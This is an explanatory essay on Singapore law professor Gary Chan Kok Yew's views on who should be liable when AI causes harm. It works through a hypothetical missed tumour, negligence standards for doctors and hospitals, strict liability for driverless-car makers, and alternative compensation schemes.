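# Gary Chan Kok Yew on who should be liable when AI causes harm

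## Chan's work and the Singapore law it starts from

Gary Chan Kok Yew is a professor of law at Singapore Management University. He writes on torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue), health law and ethics, and since at least 2019 he has also written about who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone. He argues that the ordinary law of negligence can deal with such injuries in medicine, and that existing doctrine does not justify making doctors and hospitals pay without fault. In a chapter written with two other scholars, he considers a stricter rule for the makers of driverless cars. Both positions start from Singapore's common law, which judges develop case by case, often looking to English decisions, and which Parliament can change by statute.

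Chan came to AI from general tort law. He was a magistrate and an assistant registrar of the Supreme Court in the 1990s and joined Singapore Management University in 2002. In 2018 and 2019 he gave the Supreme Court his opinions on tort law as amicus curiae, an outside expert who assists the court. The Singapore Court of Appeal and the Federal Court of Malaysia have both cited him, according to his curriculum vitae (Singapore Management University, 2026). He co-wrote *The Law of Torts in Singapore*, a textbook first published in 2011, and a third edition with Lee Pey Woan and Aaron Yoong is forthcoming. At a Singapore Academy of Law seminar on personal injury on 24 July 2026, he gave an overview of product liability, which is a maker's or supplier's liability for harm from a defective product.

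Chan's main writing on AI liability begins with *AI, data and private law* (Chan and Yip, 2021), a book he edited with the legal scholar Man Yip. Legal experts from Singapore, the UK, Israel and Korea wrote for it on subjects ranging from data trusts to driverless vehicles. Chan's own contribution, *Medical AI, standard of care in negligence and tort law* (Chan, 2021), grew out of a talk at a university conference in December 2019 and defends a fault-based approach to AI in medical care. He returned to healthcare in a journal article, *AI in healthcare* (Chan, 2026), which discusses the role of regulatory guidelines. His curriculum vitae lists the article under 2025, but it appears in the journal's June 2026 issue. The driverless-car discussion is in "Tort Law", a chapter in both the 2021 and 2025 editions of *Law and Technology in Singapore*. Chan wrote the chapter with Kumaralingam Amirthalingam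 and Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, so its views are those of all three.

In the introduction to the 2021 book, Chan and Yip argue that private law provides a "first-draft regulatory framework" for new technology. Private law governs dealings between private parties and consists chiefly of contract, tort and property. The phrase comes from Justice Cuéllar of the Supreme Court of California, who used it about inventions from aviation to email. When a new machine causes a dispute, a judge must decide it without waiting for the legislature, by applying an old rule, extending one slightly or occasionally making a new one. Chan and Yip say this does not make private law superior to legislation or a replacement for it, and Cuéllar had already conceded that the draft might be imperfect.

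### A missed tumour

Suppose a Singapore hospital runs its chest scans through software that marks suspicious spots. The software marks nothing on one patient's scan, a radiologist checks the scan and also finds nothing, and the patient goes home. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan and has since spread.

Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care owed to the victim. If the patient sues in negligence, the court will consider duty, breach, causation, remoteness and any defences. The patient must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, that is, show that it is more likely true than not.

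The first question is whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), summarises the test that the Court of Appeal laid down in the *Spandeck* case of 2007. Harm to the claimant must have been reasonably foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must have been close and direct enough (proximity), and there must be no policy reason against imposing a duty. A doctor and a hospital clearly owe their patient a duty. It is less clear that the company that trained the scan-reading software does, because it has never met the patient. The lawyers and academics whom IMDA convened discussed a different example, a general-purpose AI agent, and worried about imposing a duty to the world at large. The argument for a duty is easier to make for scan-reading software,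 since the people it can hurt are mostly the people whose scans it reads.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a person in the defendant's position. In *Noor Azlin* (2019), a Singapore case about a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer, the Court of Appeal accepted that emergency doctors work at speed and may concentrate on the symptoms in front of them. It expected a more thorough follow-up from the respiratory specialist, the last doctor with a chance to notice the shadow on the lung. A court would presumably distinguish similarly between a radiologist working with AI and a ward doctor who only receives the report.

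The claim can fail on causation even if the carelessness is clear. If the cancer was already untreatable at the first scan, the misreading did not cause the worse outcome. The remoteness rule also limits recovery to types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, though IMDA points out that the exact way the harm came about need not have been. Untreated cancer is a foreseeable result of missing a tumour, so showing that nobody could have predicted this particular software error would help the hospital little. The most likely defence is contributory negligence. If the patient ignored a letter asking for a repeat scan, the court can reduce the damages.

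The radiologist might be liable for a careless reading, and the hospital for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or maintaining the system. Chan calls doctors and hospitals "AI implementers" because they put a system to use. The AI developer, who designed or trained the software, and the manufacturer, which sold it as a medical device, might also be liable, though one company may well be both. The patient would normally have to sue the developer or manufacturer in tort, because a person outside a contract generally cannot enforce it, even if the hospital's purchase contract makes generous promises about accuracy.

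A hospital can also be liable for someone else's carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the work, so a hospital is liable for the carelessness of a radiologist it employs even if its managers did nothing wrong. A non-delegable duty is a duty to ensure that care is taken, and giving the task to someone else does not discharge it. If a hospital owes such a duty and sends its scans to an outside firm, it cannot defend itself by saying that the firm had a good reputation.

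Somebody must still have been careless in both of those situations. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm without proof of fault. A patient suing under a strict product liability regime would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the manufacturer could not avoid liability by proving that it had tested the software diligently. Chan maintains that vicarious liability and non-delegable duties do not by themselves lead to strict liability for doctors and hospitals.

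Singapore law already includes some strict liability. The tort in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a burst reservoir that flooded a mine, makes a landowner liable when a dangerous thing escapes from the land. Some members of IMDA's group thought this a useful analogy for an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly. Others were wary of calling such systems dangerous things, and scan-reading software is even harder to see that way.

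### How a court judges a doctor

For diagnosis and treatment, Singapore courts take their standard largely from the medical profession. Under the *Bolam*–*Bolitho* test, named after two English cases, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of peers would support the practice and their view is logically defensible. In the missed tumour case, the radiologist would call experts to say that competent colleagues also accept a clear result from the software after only briefly checking for themselves. That evidence would satisfy the *Bolam* half of the test, but the *Bolitho* half allows the judge to ask whether the practice makes sense. If the manufacturer's own trials showed that the software often missed small tumours, experts who ignored those trials would struggle to defend their view.

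The same test also governed what doctors had to tell their patients until the Singapore Court of Appeal changed the law in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien and another* (2017). Like the imagined scan, the scan in that case was ambiguous, but it showed too much rather than too little.

In July 2010 Hii, a Malaysian businessman, had a scan that showed two spots in his pancreas. An MRI the next day found nothing. A panel of specialists at the National Cancer Centre thought the spots were real, but could not tell whether the one at the head of the pancreas was a tumour or a build-up of normal cells. The panel recommended removing the other spot and mentioned waiting six months for a new scan as a second option. The surgeon favoured taking out both, and Hii agreed. The operation led to life-threatening complications, and Hii complained that it had turned out to be unnecessary. He sued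 the surgeon and the centre over the diagnosis and the advice, and lost in the High Court and on appeal.

The appeal judges nonetheless used the case to revise the law on medical advice. They adopted a "somewhat more patient-centric approach" because patients have the right to decide what happens to them and need information to do so. The UK Supreme Court had moved in the same direction two years earlier. Singapore's Attorney-General, though not a party, had filed submissions out of concern for the cost of healthcare, and the judges said their standard balanced the interests of doctor and patient. They kept the Bolam–Bolitho test for diagnosis and treatment.

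Parliament then changed the law on medical advice. *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, by the law firm Kennedys, links the change to a series of disciplinary cases. In one, a tribunal fined a doctor $100,000 for not explaining the risks of a fairly routine steroid injection, but a higher court later overturned the decision. A Ministry of Health workgroup reported in 2019 that some doctors admitted to practising defensively. Section 37 of the Civil Law Act, in force since 1 July 2022, now sets the standard for advice and partly returns to the earlier test. A healthcare professional must act in a way that a respectable body of medical opinion accepts, and that opinion must be logical. But the peers must now consider whether the patient received the information that someone in the same circumstances would reasonably require for an informed decision, as well as anything the professional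 knew or should have known was material to this particular patient. The professional needs a reasonable justification for withholding material information.

The missed tumour falls under Bolam–Bolitho, while section 37 would govern a complaint that nobody had told the patient about the software. It is uncertain whether that complaint would succeed. In a 2025 childbirth case, the High Court declined to require explicit consent for every act within a medical procedure, which may suggest that a hospital need not tell patients about each tool it uses. A patient who asks whether a human will read the scan has a stronger case, because section 37 takes into account the concerns a patient has voiced.

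### Defective AI

Singapore has no statute that sets out who must compensate the victim of a defective AI system. Drew & Napier's *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a practice guide from a Singapore law firm, current to 21 May 2026, reports that the country has no product liability law like those of the UK or the European Union and no special liability rules for AI. A claimant has to rely on negligence, contract and general statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. No statutory presumption (a fact the court accepts unless the other side disproves it) helps the claimant connect a defendant's fault with what the software did. IMDA says that the existing product liability rules apply only in narrow situations, such as when consumer goods fail prescribed safety standards, and do not cover losses arising from AI. Its working group advised against enacting wider rules without further study.

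Medical software is regulated more closely, but in a different way. The Health Products Act requires registration of medical devices that use machine learning, and applicants must submit details of the training and test data. According to an older country guide from Legal 500, a legal directory, the regulator can suspend or cancel a registration if a device's safety has changed. That might protect future patients, but it does not compensate the patient whose tumour was missed.

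Singapore's courts have not settled how negligence law applies to AI. Tay (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Comparative Guide*, expected it to apply but knew of no reported Singapore case on how. Ten months later, Drew & Napier still found no court case over damage from AI that had failed to perform as expected. Judges have reprimanded lawyers and litigants for citing fake cases generated by AI. The closest to a leading authority is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute in which trading software sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The Court of Appeal upheld the trades after asking what the programmer had known. However, the case did not involve a negligence claim, and the software always gave the same output for the same input.

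This is a problem for the idea of private law as a first draft. Judges can write that draft only when somebody sues and the case goes to judgment, and they have not yet ruled on injuries from AI. Chan's account of how negligence law would handle medical AI is therefore a prediction based on cases about human doctors.

The government has not committed to anything different. In May 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information was asked in Parliament whether it was considering strict liability for harm from large language models. MDDI (2026) replied that courts could apply existing tort and contract law, and that it would keep studying, with practitioners, academics and industry, whether any accountability gaps called for new measures. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the minister, Josephine Teo, said in October that Singapore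 was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that her colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament on 4 November that work on safeguards and standards for AI agents was still under way.

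## Fault-based liability for doctors and hospitals

Chan's 2021 chapter begins with the growing evidence that AI can outperform doctors at diagnosis, but accepts that it still makes mistakes. He proposes that doctors and hospitals should be liable for the resulting harm only when they were at fault. He thinks the standard of care is flexible enough for medical AI because it lets a judge weigh patient welfare, efficiency, medical innovation and the profession's ethical guidelines.

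The standard is flexible because of how courts decide what is reasonable. In SMU City Perspectives' *Untangling the legal web* (2023), an interview on his university's website, Chan lists the relevant factors: the foreseeable risks, the potential harm, the cost of precautions, the usual practice in the field, and the purpose and benefits of the activity. A change in any of these can change what the law requires. For example, a radiologist has little excuse for skipping a two-minute second look at a scan if it might catch a cancer, but a judge might accept a quicker check if the second look would delay every other patient's results by a month. The standard can also rise without legislation, as precautions that were unusual when a tool was new become routine.

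Holding hospitals liable without fault when they use AI might also penalise the safer method. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard double reading. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Screening with AI missed about a fifth of the cancers, compared with about a quarter for standard screening. If a hospital had to compensate every woman whose cancer it missed with AI, but only the victims of careless reading when it worked without AI, it could face more successful claims with AI even though it missed fewer cancers.

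A drawback of the fault rule is that a woman whose cancer a careful hospital missed gets no compensation, while other patients benefit from the new method. In the interview, Chan reports that some commentators fear strict liability would deter hospitals from using AI, while others favour it because fault is so hard to prove in these cases.

### The hospital's decisions

In the case of the missed tumour, the hospital made its first relevant decision when it chose the software. Chan advises hospitals to carry out due diligence on each tool, which includes having clinicians read the relevant material and question the developer. Here, they could ask how often the software misses small tumours and whether the developer tested it on similar patients and scanners. Tools already in clinical use can perform poorly. Sánchez cites one for predicting sepsis that scored 0.63 in an independent test, on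 a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that relied only on a brochure when buying its scan software would probably breach its duty even if the radiologist read the scan carefully. The patient would still have to show that proper checks would have changed the outcome.

Chan also encourages hospitals to train the staff who use such tools, though Singapore had no mandatory training when he gave the interview. English courts may treat poor training as a serious failing, judging from Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The law firm summarises a legal statement by the taskforce, an expert group, on how existing law applies to AI. If a professional does not understand a tool well enough, that supports an argument that they could not have used it with reasonable care.

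Training may not prevent the error, however. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. A careful hospital might therefore ask its radiologists to form their own view before they see the software's marks. Sánchez calls this habit calibrated reliance, and adds that nobody has yet shown that it improves patient outcomes.

Once the software is in use, Chan expects the hospital to monitor its performance and review it regularly. One practical reason is that a model's performance may drift over time, according to guidance dated September 2026 from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The guidance recommends recording which version of a tool was in use at any given time. If the scan software had been missing more tumours since an update, a hospital that tracked the software's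 errors might have noticed before this patient arrived.

Hospitals may also need to monitor whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI. In a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of such examinations afterwards. Sánchez cautions that one study of this design cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is. But a hospital that knows of the finding would struggle to argue that a loss of skill was unforeseeable.

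### Accepting or rejecting the output

A radiologist might accept an AI's wrong recommendation, or reject a correct one and choose a treatment that injures the patient. Chan told SMU City Perspectives that it was "unclear at the moment" whether the doctor would be negligent in either case. He thought one would probably need to know more about the doctor's reasons for accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

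In the case of the missed tumour, the radiologist accepts the software's reading. In the reverse case, the software marks a spot, the radiologist dismisses it as an old scar, and it turns out to be cancer. The bad outcome alone does not prove negligence in either case. A radiologist who agreed with the software has a reasonable defence if they studied the scan first, but probably not if they agreed because forty more scans were waiting.

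A court would normally consider the views of the radiologist's peers under the Bolam–Bolitho test. Chan says these views are hard to anticipate while medical AI is still new. He thinks the test leaves room for innovation, because the support of one responsible body of opinion can be enough even if another disagrees. The test is less favourable to patients, because if some respectable radiologists trust the software on apparently clear scans and others never do, a defendant could find expert support for either course.

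Peer opinion must be logical, which gives patients some protection, and research is starting to provide the evidence they would need to challenge it. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, although the studies were small or not randomised. If an expert testified that a glance was enough after the software found nothing, they would have to address those results.

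There is also evidence that doctors reject good advice. In a randomised trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial with an old model, and it used written cases rather than patients. If stronger studies find the same thing, doctors will need better reasons for overriding the software, and hospitals may even need a reason for not having it. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce suggests that a radiologist could face criticism for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumours.

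Chan says negligence law would probably not require doctors to understand or explain the intricacies of a model, but that they should know how reliable it is for the intended use. A radiologist should know, for instance, if the software often misses tumours below a certain size, but need not know how its neural network produces a mark. This seems right for scans, since doctors already prescribe some drugs based on trial results without fully understanding how the drugs work.

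NHS Resolution asks somewhat more of clinicians, who should be able to interpret a tool's recommendation and document any reasons for following or overriding it. Such a note would give a court the information that Chan says it needs. But some tools' recommendations are easier to interpret than others. A radiologist can check a tool's mark against the scan, whereas a doctor who receives only a risk score from an opaque system has much less to check.

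Chan's question also assumes that a doctor makes the final decision, but some systems already work without a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist reviewed the results at the point of care. The software detected 87.2% of cases, so it missed about one in eight. A patient whose disease was missed could not claim that a doctor had carelessly accepted the output. A claim against the hospital would depend on whether it was reasonable to use the system at all, and with results like these the hospital might well win.

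Software that takes actions raises the same difficulty. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How* (2026), a senior minister of state at Singapore's health ministry told a conference that a professional can review an AI-drafted note before anything happens, but that the risk changes when AI can act. He asked what authority such a system should have, and whether staff could stop it quickly and reconstruct what it had done. Under a fault-based rule, these become questions about whether the hospital took enough care when it set up the system.

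### Telling the patient

Chan warns healthcare providers against "information dumping", or giving patients details irrelevant to them. He encourages patients to ask whether doctors have used an AI tool for similar conditions and how safe and reliable it was. If its use would be experimental, he says patients should ask about alternatives but not ignore the potential benefits.

This is sensible advice for a patient who knows about the software, but someone who goes for a routine chest scan may not know that AI is involved, and so may have no reason to ask. Section 37 of the Civil Law Act partly fills this gap, because it covers information that a patient in those circumstances would reasonably require, whether or not the patient asks. In an ordinary case, it might be enough to say that software assists the radiologist, who also reads every scan. A hospital that was trying out the software,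 or using it in place of a second radiologist, would have to explain more.

The patient with the missed tumour might lose even if there was a clear failure to disclose. The patient would have to show that the information would have made a difference, perhaps by prompting a request for a second human reading, and that the second reader would probably have seen the tumour.

### Guidelines without legal force

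In 2021, Singapore's health ministry, its Health Sciences Authority and the agency Integrated Health Information Systems wrote the country's first AI in Healthcare Guidelines, which are not legally binding. According to the OECD, the guidelines mainly concerned AI medical devices and secondarily other AI used in healthcare. Chan told SMU City Perspectives that the guidelines advised developers on design and testing, and listed precautions for implementers to take before using medical AI.

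In his later article, Chan asks how such guidelines can nonetheless inform the standard of care, for example on relying on medical AI, disclosing its use and dealing with its opacity. Once the health ministry has published a warning about a risk, a hospital can hardly say that the risk was unforeseeable. A recommended precaution is also evidence that hospitals can take it without undue burden. An expert who defends a practice that the guidelines advise against will have to explain why, which bears on whether the opinion is logical. Clyde & Co reports a similar position in the UK, where courts consider guidelines alongside expert evidence.

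Compliance with guidelines does not by itself determine whether a hospital is liable. A hospital might have a good reason to depart from a guideline, and it could follow every recommendation and still treat a particular patient carelessly.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MOH and HSA launch refreshed AI in Healthcare Guidelines* (2026) reports that version 2.0 of the guidelines, published on 10 March 2026, clarifies the separate responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Deployers are healthcare organisations and users are healthcare professionals, two groups that Chan's term "AI implementers" puts together.

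The distinction could matter in the missed-tumour case. The hospital might argue that the radiologist should have noticed the software getting worse, and the radiologist might reply that only the hospital had the performance figures. A guideline that assigned monitoring to deployers would favour the radiologist. It would carry less weight in a dispute about a scan from 2024, because a court judges conduct by the standards of the time.

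### Paying for someone else's carelessness

Chan told SMU City Perspectives that a hospital may be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent use of software even if it chose the software with due diligence. But in his 2021 chapter, he concludes that neither vicarious liability nor the non-delegable duty in itself supports making hospitals and doctors strictly liable for injuries from medical AI.

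The law on vicarious liability supports Chan's view. If a radiologist reads a scan with reasonable care, the radiologist has committed no wrong for which the hospital could be vicariously liable. The software cannot be treated as the careless employee instead, since AI has no legal personality and, as Clyde & Co notes, liability does not attach to the system itself.

The non-delegable duty is a harder case, because it is the hospital's own duty and covers work by people it does not employ. Chan's chapter deals with Malaysian as well as Singapore law. A little over two years after it, Malaysia's highest court, the Federal Court, considered the scope of this duty in *Siow Ching Yee v Columbia Asia Sdn Bhd* (2024). A man had bled heavily twelve days after throat and sinus surgery elsewhere, and his family took him to a nearer private hospital. There, the negligence of an anaesthetist who worked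 as an independent contractor caused him permanent brain damage. The hospital argued that it had merely provided the facilities, equipment and nurses.

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held only the anaesthetist liable. The Federal Court reversed them by four to one and held the hospital liable too, for about RM2.1 million, according to *Revisiting the Doctrine of Non-Delegable Duty of Care*, a case note by the law firm Skrine. The majority relied on a Malaysian statute that regulates private hospitals and on a five-part test from the English case of *Woodland*. Under that test, the patient must be vulnerable and dependent on the hospital, already be in its care, and have no control over how it performs its duty. The hospital must have delegated an integral part of that duty, and the delegate must have performed that part negligently.

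The ruling widens who can be liable but still requires fault, because the delegate must have been negligent. If the anaesthetist had taken reasonable care, the patient would have lost against the hospital as well. For the hospital, however, the result looks much like strict liability, because the trial judge had not found it careless in choosing the anaesthetist or in providing its facilities and system of work. The dissenting judge called the non-delegable duty an exception to the fault principle and thought it would impose a "grossly unfair burden" on health institutions. Chan's conclusion therefore holds, with the qualification that a hospital may have to pay damages without being at fault itself.

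Under the Malaysian approach, a private hospital would probably be liable for the missed tumour if it had sent the scan to an outside firm whose radiologist read it carelessly. The outcome is less clear if the radiologist was careful but the developer had trained the software badly. The patient would have to argue that the hospital had delegated part of the diagnosis to the developer, and the hospital would reply that it had only bought a tool. If everyone took reasonable care and the software still missed the tumour, the claim would fail because no delegate was negligent. To hold the hospital liable, a court would have to treat the software's error as a person's carelessness, which the Malaysian judges had no reason to consider.

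A Singapore court need not follow the ruling in any case, and it would not have the Malaysian statute to rely on.

English law appears to draw a similar line. Clyde & Co says that an NHS trust, the body that runs a public hospital, keeps its non-delegable duty when it uses AI diagnostic tools, and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The firm also says that where a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, the defendant will argue that there was no breach and the claim fails. The two statements are consistent if a trust that failed to take care is liable even when the tool was defective, but a defect alone does not prove that the trust failed to take care.

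English courts have not yet tested any of this. NHS Resolution recorded 15,236 new clinical claims in 2025/26, up from 14,428, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. In its September 2026 guidance, it still describes AI as "relatively novel from a claims perspective", says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI tools, and asks hospitals to report potential claims early.

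It also expects patients to sue the NHS far more often than the companies that make the software. In New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, objects that clinicians risk bearing all the legal responsibility when a defective system harms a patient. The society has an obvious interest, but its complaint shows a limit of the fault-based approach. A careful doctor has a defence under Chan's rule but may still have to go through a lawsuit because the developer is harder to sue. A hospital that pays can recover the money from the developer only if its contract allows this or the developer is itself liable for the patient's injury.

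## Strict liability and the makers of AI systems

In Singapore, an injured person who sues the maker of an AI system usually has to prove that the maker was careless. Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim (2025), in *Tort law*, consider whether this burden is too heavy for people injured by driverless cars.

### Driverless cars

*Who's Liable When Machines Make Mistakes?* (2025), Nanyang Technological University's summary of the chapter, describes the obstacles. Developers often refuse to reveal their code. Machine-learning systems are "black boxes" that even their creators struggle to explain, and their training data may be inadequate or flawed.

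To win a negligence claim, an injured pedestrian must show what a reasonable manufacturer would have done differently. Suppose a self-driving car failed to brake for a man pushing a bicycle at night. The training data may have contained too few people like him, but he cannot check that without seeing the data. Seeing the code might not help either, because it contains no instruction to ignore bicycles.

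NTU concludes that traditional negligence law "simply won't work here", which goes a little too far. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant documents, so secrecy is not always a permanent obstacle. A manufacturer that never tested its car at night would also be careless, whatever was happening inside the neural network. The argument is stronger when a manufacturer tested its car thoroughly, or appears to have, and the car still hit someone for reasons nobody can explain.

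NTU reports that regulators may need to impose strict liability on manufacturers in such cases or create a new product liability regime. Otherwise victims will struggle to get compensation and the public may lose trust in the cars. A strict liability rule might require the pedestrian to prove only that the car caused the injury, while a product liability claim normally also requires proof of a defect. If nobody can explain why the car failed to brake, a defect may be almost as hard to prove as carelessness.

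In 2020, the Singapore Academy of Law's Law Reform Committee compared negligence, product liability and no-fault compensation for accidents involving driverless cars. An injured pedestrian would have the least to prove under no-fault compensation, typically only that the accident caused the injury. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm its own cars do. A no-fault scheme can instead draw on a common fund or on insurance, so a manufacturer with dangerous cars might pay no more than its rivals unless the scheme adjusts their contributions.

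Lim had already written a book on the subject, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* (2018). According to Seng's (2019) review, the book concentrates on the manufacturer's liability in negligence. It also covers the difficulty of verifying software and the limitations of strict liability for product defects, and ends by arguing for active regulation. The book and the later chapter therefore both include a role for regulators, though the book gives more weight to negligence than NTU's summary of the chapter does.

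Seng's main criticism shows how hard it would be to set a standard of care for these cars. Lim argues that a careful manufacturer should use more sensors, maps and training data. Seng replies that extra devices also add noise. For example, a second laser sensor might detect an unclassifiable object in the distance while the main sensor and the map show an empty road. In a negligence case, a judge would have to decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have programmed the car to drive on, slow down, stop or ask for human help. Strict liability without a defect requirement would avoid that question, but a product liability claim over the car's design might raise it again.

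Seng also thinks the book should have given more attention to the developer that integrates the sensors, maps and safety systems, which may be a different company from the manufacturer. If the chapter's proposal makes only the manufacturer strictly liable, a car company could end up paying for harm caused by software it bought from someone else and understands little better than the pedestrian does.

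### Cars and hospitals

The chapter's suggestion is legally consistent with Chan's case for fault-based liability in medicine because the defendants are different. A manufacturer can choose the training data, change the design and spread the cost of injuries across the price of its cars, whereas a hospital can test and monitor a scanning tool but usually cannot retrain it. The closest equivalent to a hospital would be a company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis, and a rule aimed at manufacturers would not necessarily make that company strictly liable.

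The victims also differ. The pedestrian is a stranger who never agreed to the risk and was probably healthy before the crash. A patient has a doctor who already owes a duty of care, and often has an illness that could have caused the same harm anyway. When a car hits a pedestrian in plain view, something has usually gone wrong, whereas even good screening misses some cancers. If a hospital had to pay for every harmful miss, it would have to pay even for those that good screening could not have prevented.

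This contrast has exceptions. A passenger in a driverless taxi chose to use the service, much as a patient does, and a patient may not know that software is reading the scan. Medical software can also have the features that are given as reasons for strict liability: secret code, unexplained outputs and poor training data. If those reasons justify strict liability for a car manufacturer, they seem to justify it for the company that trained the scan-reading software.

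The chapter does not appear to extend its proposal that far. NTU asks whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer should be responsible for an error involving diagnostic AI, but does not answer. It adds that such dilemmas may require rethinking the "reasonable person" test in negligence.

The two positions also rely on different institutions. Judges can apply Chan's flexible standard of care to medical AI without new legislation, while NTU assigns the change for driverless cars to regulators. Singapore's courts have sometimes been inventive. In *ACB v Thomson Medical*, where a clinic used sperm from the wrong donor in an IVF treatment, the court refused to award the full cost of raising the child but created a new kind of negligence damages for "loss of genetic affinity". Making manufacturers liable without negligence would be a bigger step, and a legislature is better placed to settle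 the questions it would raise about insurance and about which companies count as manufacturers.

The two works could be reconciled by holding that implementers should be liable when they are at fault, while developers and manufacturers should be strictly liable where their systems are too opaque for victims to prove fault. This is an interpretation, and Chan has not stated this position. This approach would give the patient with the missed tumour a claim against the manufacturer even if the hospital had been careful, but Singapore would almost certainly need a statute to adopt it.

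### Common enterprise liability

Benny Chan (a lawyer, not the Singapore professor) would go further and include the doctor and the hospital. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes treating doctors, hospitals and manufacturers as a single enterprise that is strictly liable for the harm. The patient with the missed tumour would have to show that the AI-assisted reading caused the injury, but not which of the three was to blame. The three would divide the cost among themselves.

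The best argument for strict liability is that each defendant may otherwise have its own defense against the patient. The radiologist could argue that relying on the software was reasonable, the hospital that it chose the software carefully, and the manufacturer that it warned that a doctor should check every result. Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Some scholars whom Benny Chan cites expect the doctrine to protect AI manufacturers as well, although it might not if the doctor merely passes on the software's diagnosis.

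Ordinary product liability may not fill the gap. American courts can infer that a product was defective if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. This works for a car whose brakes suddenly fail, but radiologists miss tumours even without software, so a missed tumour is weak evidence that the software was defective. Expert evidence is also difficult, because a patient might have to find an expert in both the medicine and the machine. Benny Chan discusses a case about the da Vinci surgical robot in which the trial court refused to let a doctor experienced in robotic surgery testify because the doctor lacked technical knowledge of that system.

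Benny Chan also argues that shared liability would give all three strong incentives to take care. In the missed tumour case, the manufacturer knows what the training data contained and the hospital knows how the software performs on its own patients. If both must pay for errors, each has a reason to demand the other's information. Sundholm (2025) likewise proposes common enterprise liability for opaque medical AI, along with more flexible and forward-looking regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration.

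But the scheme would make a radiologist who did everything right share liability for a flaw in the software, unless an employer or insurer paid. It would also need a rule for how involved an AI system must be to trigger strict liability. Because the scheme would apply only to AI, it could penalise the use of AI even where AI is the safer method. And if a small developer went bankrupt, the hospital might have to pay the developer's share.

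### Compensation without a wrong

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (2025), Sie objects that strict enterprise liability stretches tort law beyond its principles. He relies on civil recourse theory, which holds that tort law exists to let the victim of a legal wrong hold the wrongdoer accountable. On this view, if an injured patient cannot show that someone breached a duty owed to them, nobody has committed a tort, and courts should not invent one to compensate patients or deter developers.

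This is a good reason for judges to hesitate before adopting Benny Chan's scheme on their own, but it is less persuasive against legislation. Tort law already includes some strict liability, such as the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, and the UK Parliament made producers strictly liable for defective products in 1987. A defender of civil recourse could reply that these rules create their own duties, such as a duty not to injure people with a defective product. But then a legislature could create a similar duty for medical AI.

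Sie accepts that it seems harsh to leave the patient with nothing. He proposes a no-fault programme modelled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States. This would help the patient whose cancer a careful hospital missed, who would have no negligence claim under either Sie's or Gary Chan's approach. It would also spare doctors and developers the lawsuits that Sie fears could deter them from using or building AI.

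The comparison with vaccines is imperfect, however, because a vaccine injury usually happens to someone who was well, while the patient with the missed tumour was already ill. The programme would still have to decide how much of the patient's decline came from the delay and whether the software was responsible for the delay, which could involve much of the same work as a trial on causation.

### When each rule works best

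Sie and Benny Chan disagree mainly about what tort law is for. Alex Chan (2026) asks which liability rule would give everyone the right incentives. His paper, *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, presents an economic model of AI that acts as a doctor instead of assisting one.

The answer depends on what a court can learn from the medical record. In the model, this record includes the AI's inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions and follow-up instructions, and the patient's outcome. If a patient's cancer spreads after an AI reviews their symptoms, the AI might have made an avoidable mistake, the patient might have ignored its advice to have a scan, or the disease might have progressed despite good care. If a court can use the record to distinguish these causes, Alex Chan finds that strong liability for the AI's fault achieves the ideal result of accident law. The AI's side pays for the errors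 it could have prevented, and the patient still has a reason to follow advice.

If the record isn't detailed enough to separate them, that ideal may be unachievable. A payment that gives the developer a reason to improve the AI also insures patients against the consequences of ignoring the AI. This problem is familiar in insurance, but it may be smaller in medicine than the model implies, since few people would skip a cancer scan because they expected compensation.

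Alex Chan argues that when an AI and a patient both contributed to a harm, a court should use what he calls a marginal-responsibility score rather than simply look for the more probable cause. The score roughly measures how much a party's conduct contributed at the margin, so a developer could bear part of the loss even if the patient's behaviour was more likely to be the main cause.

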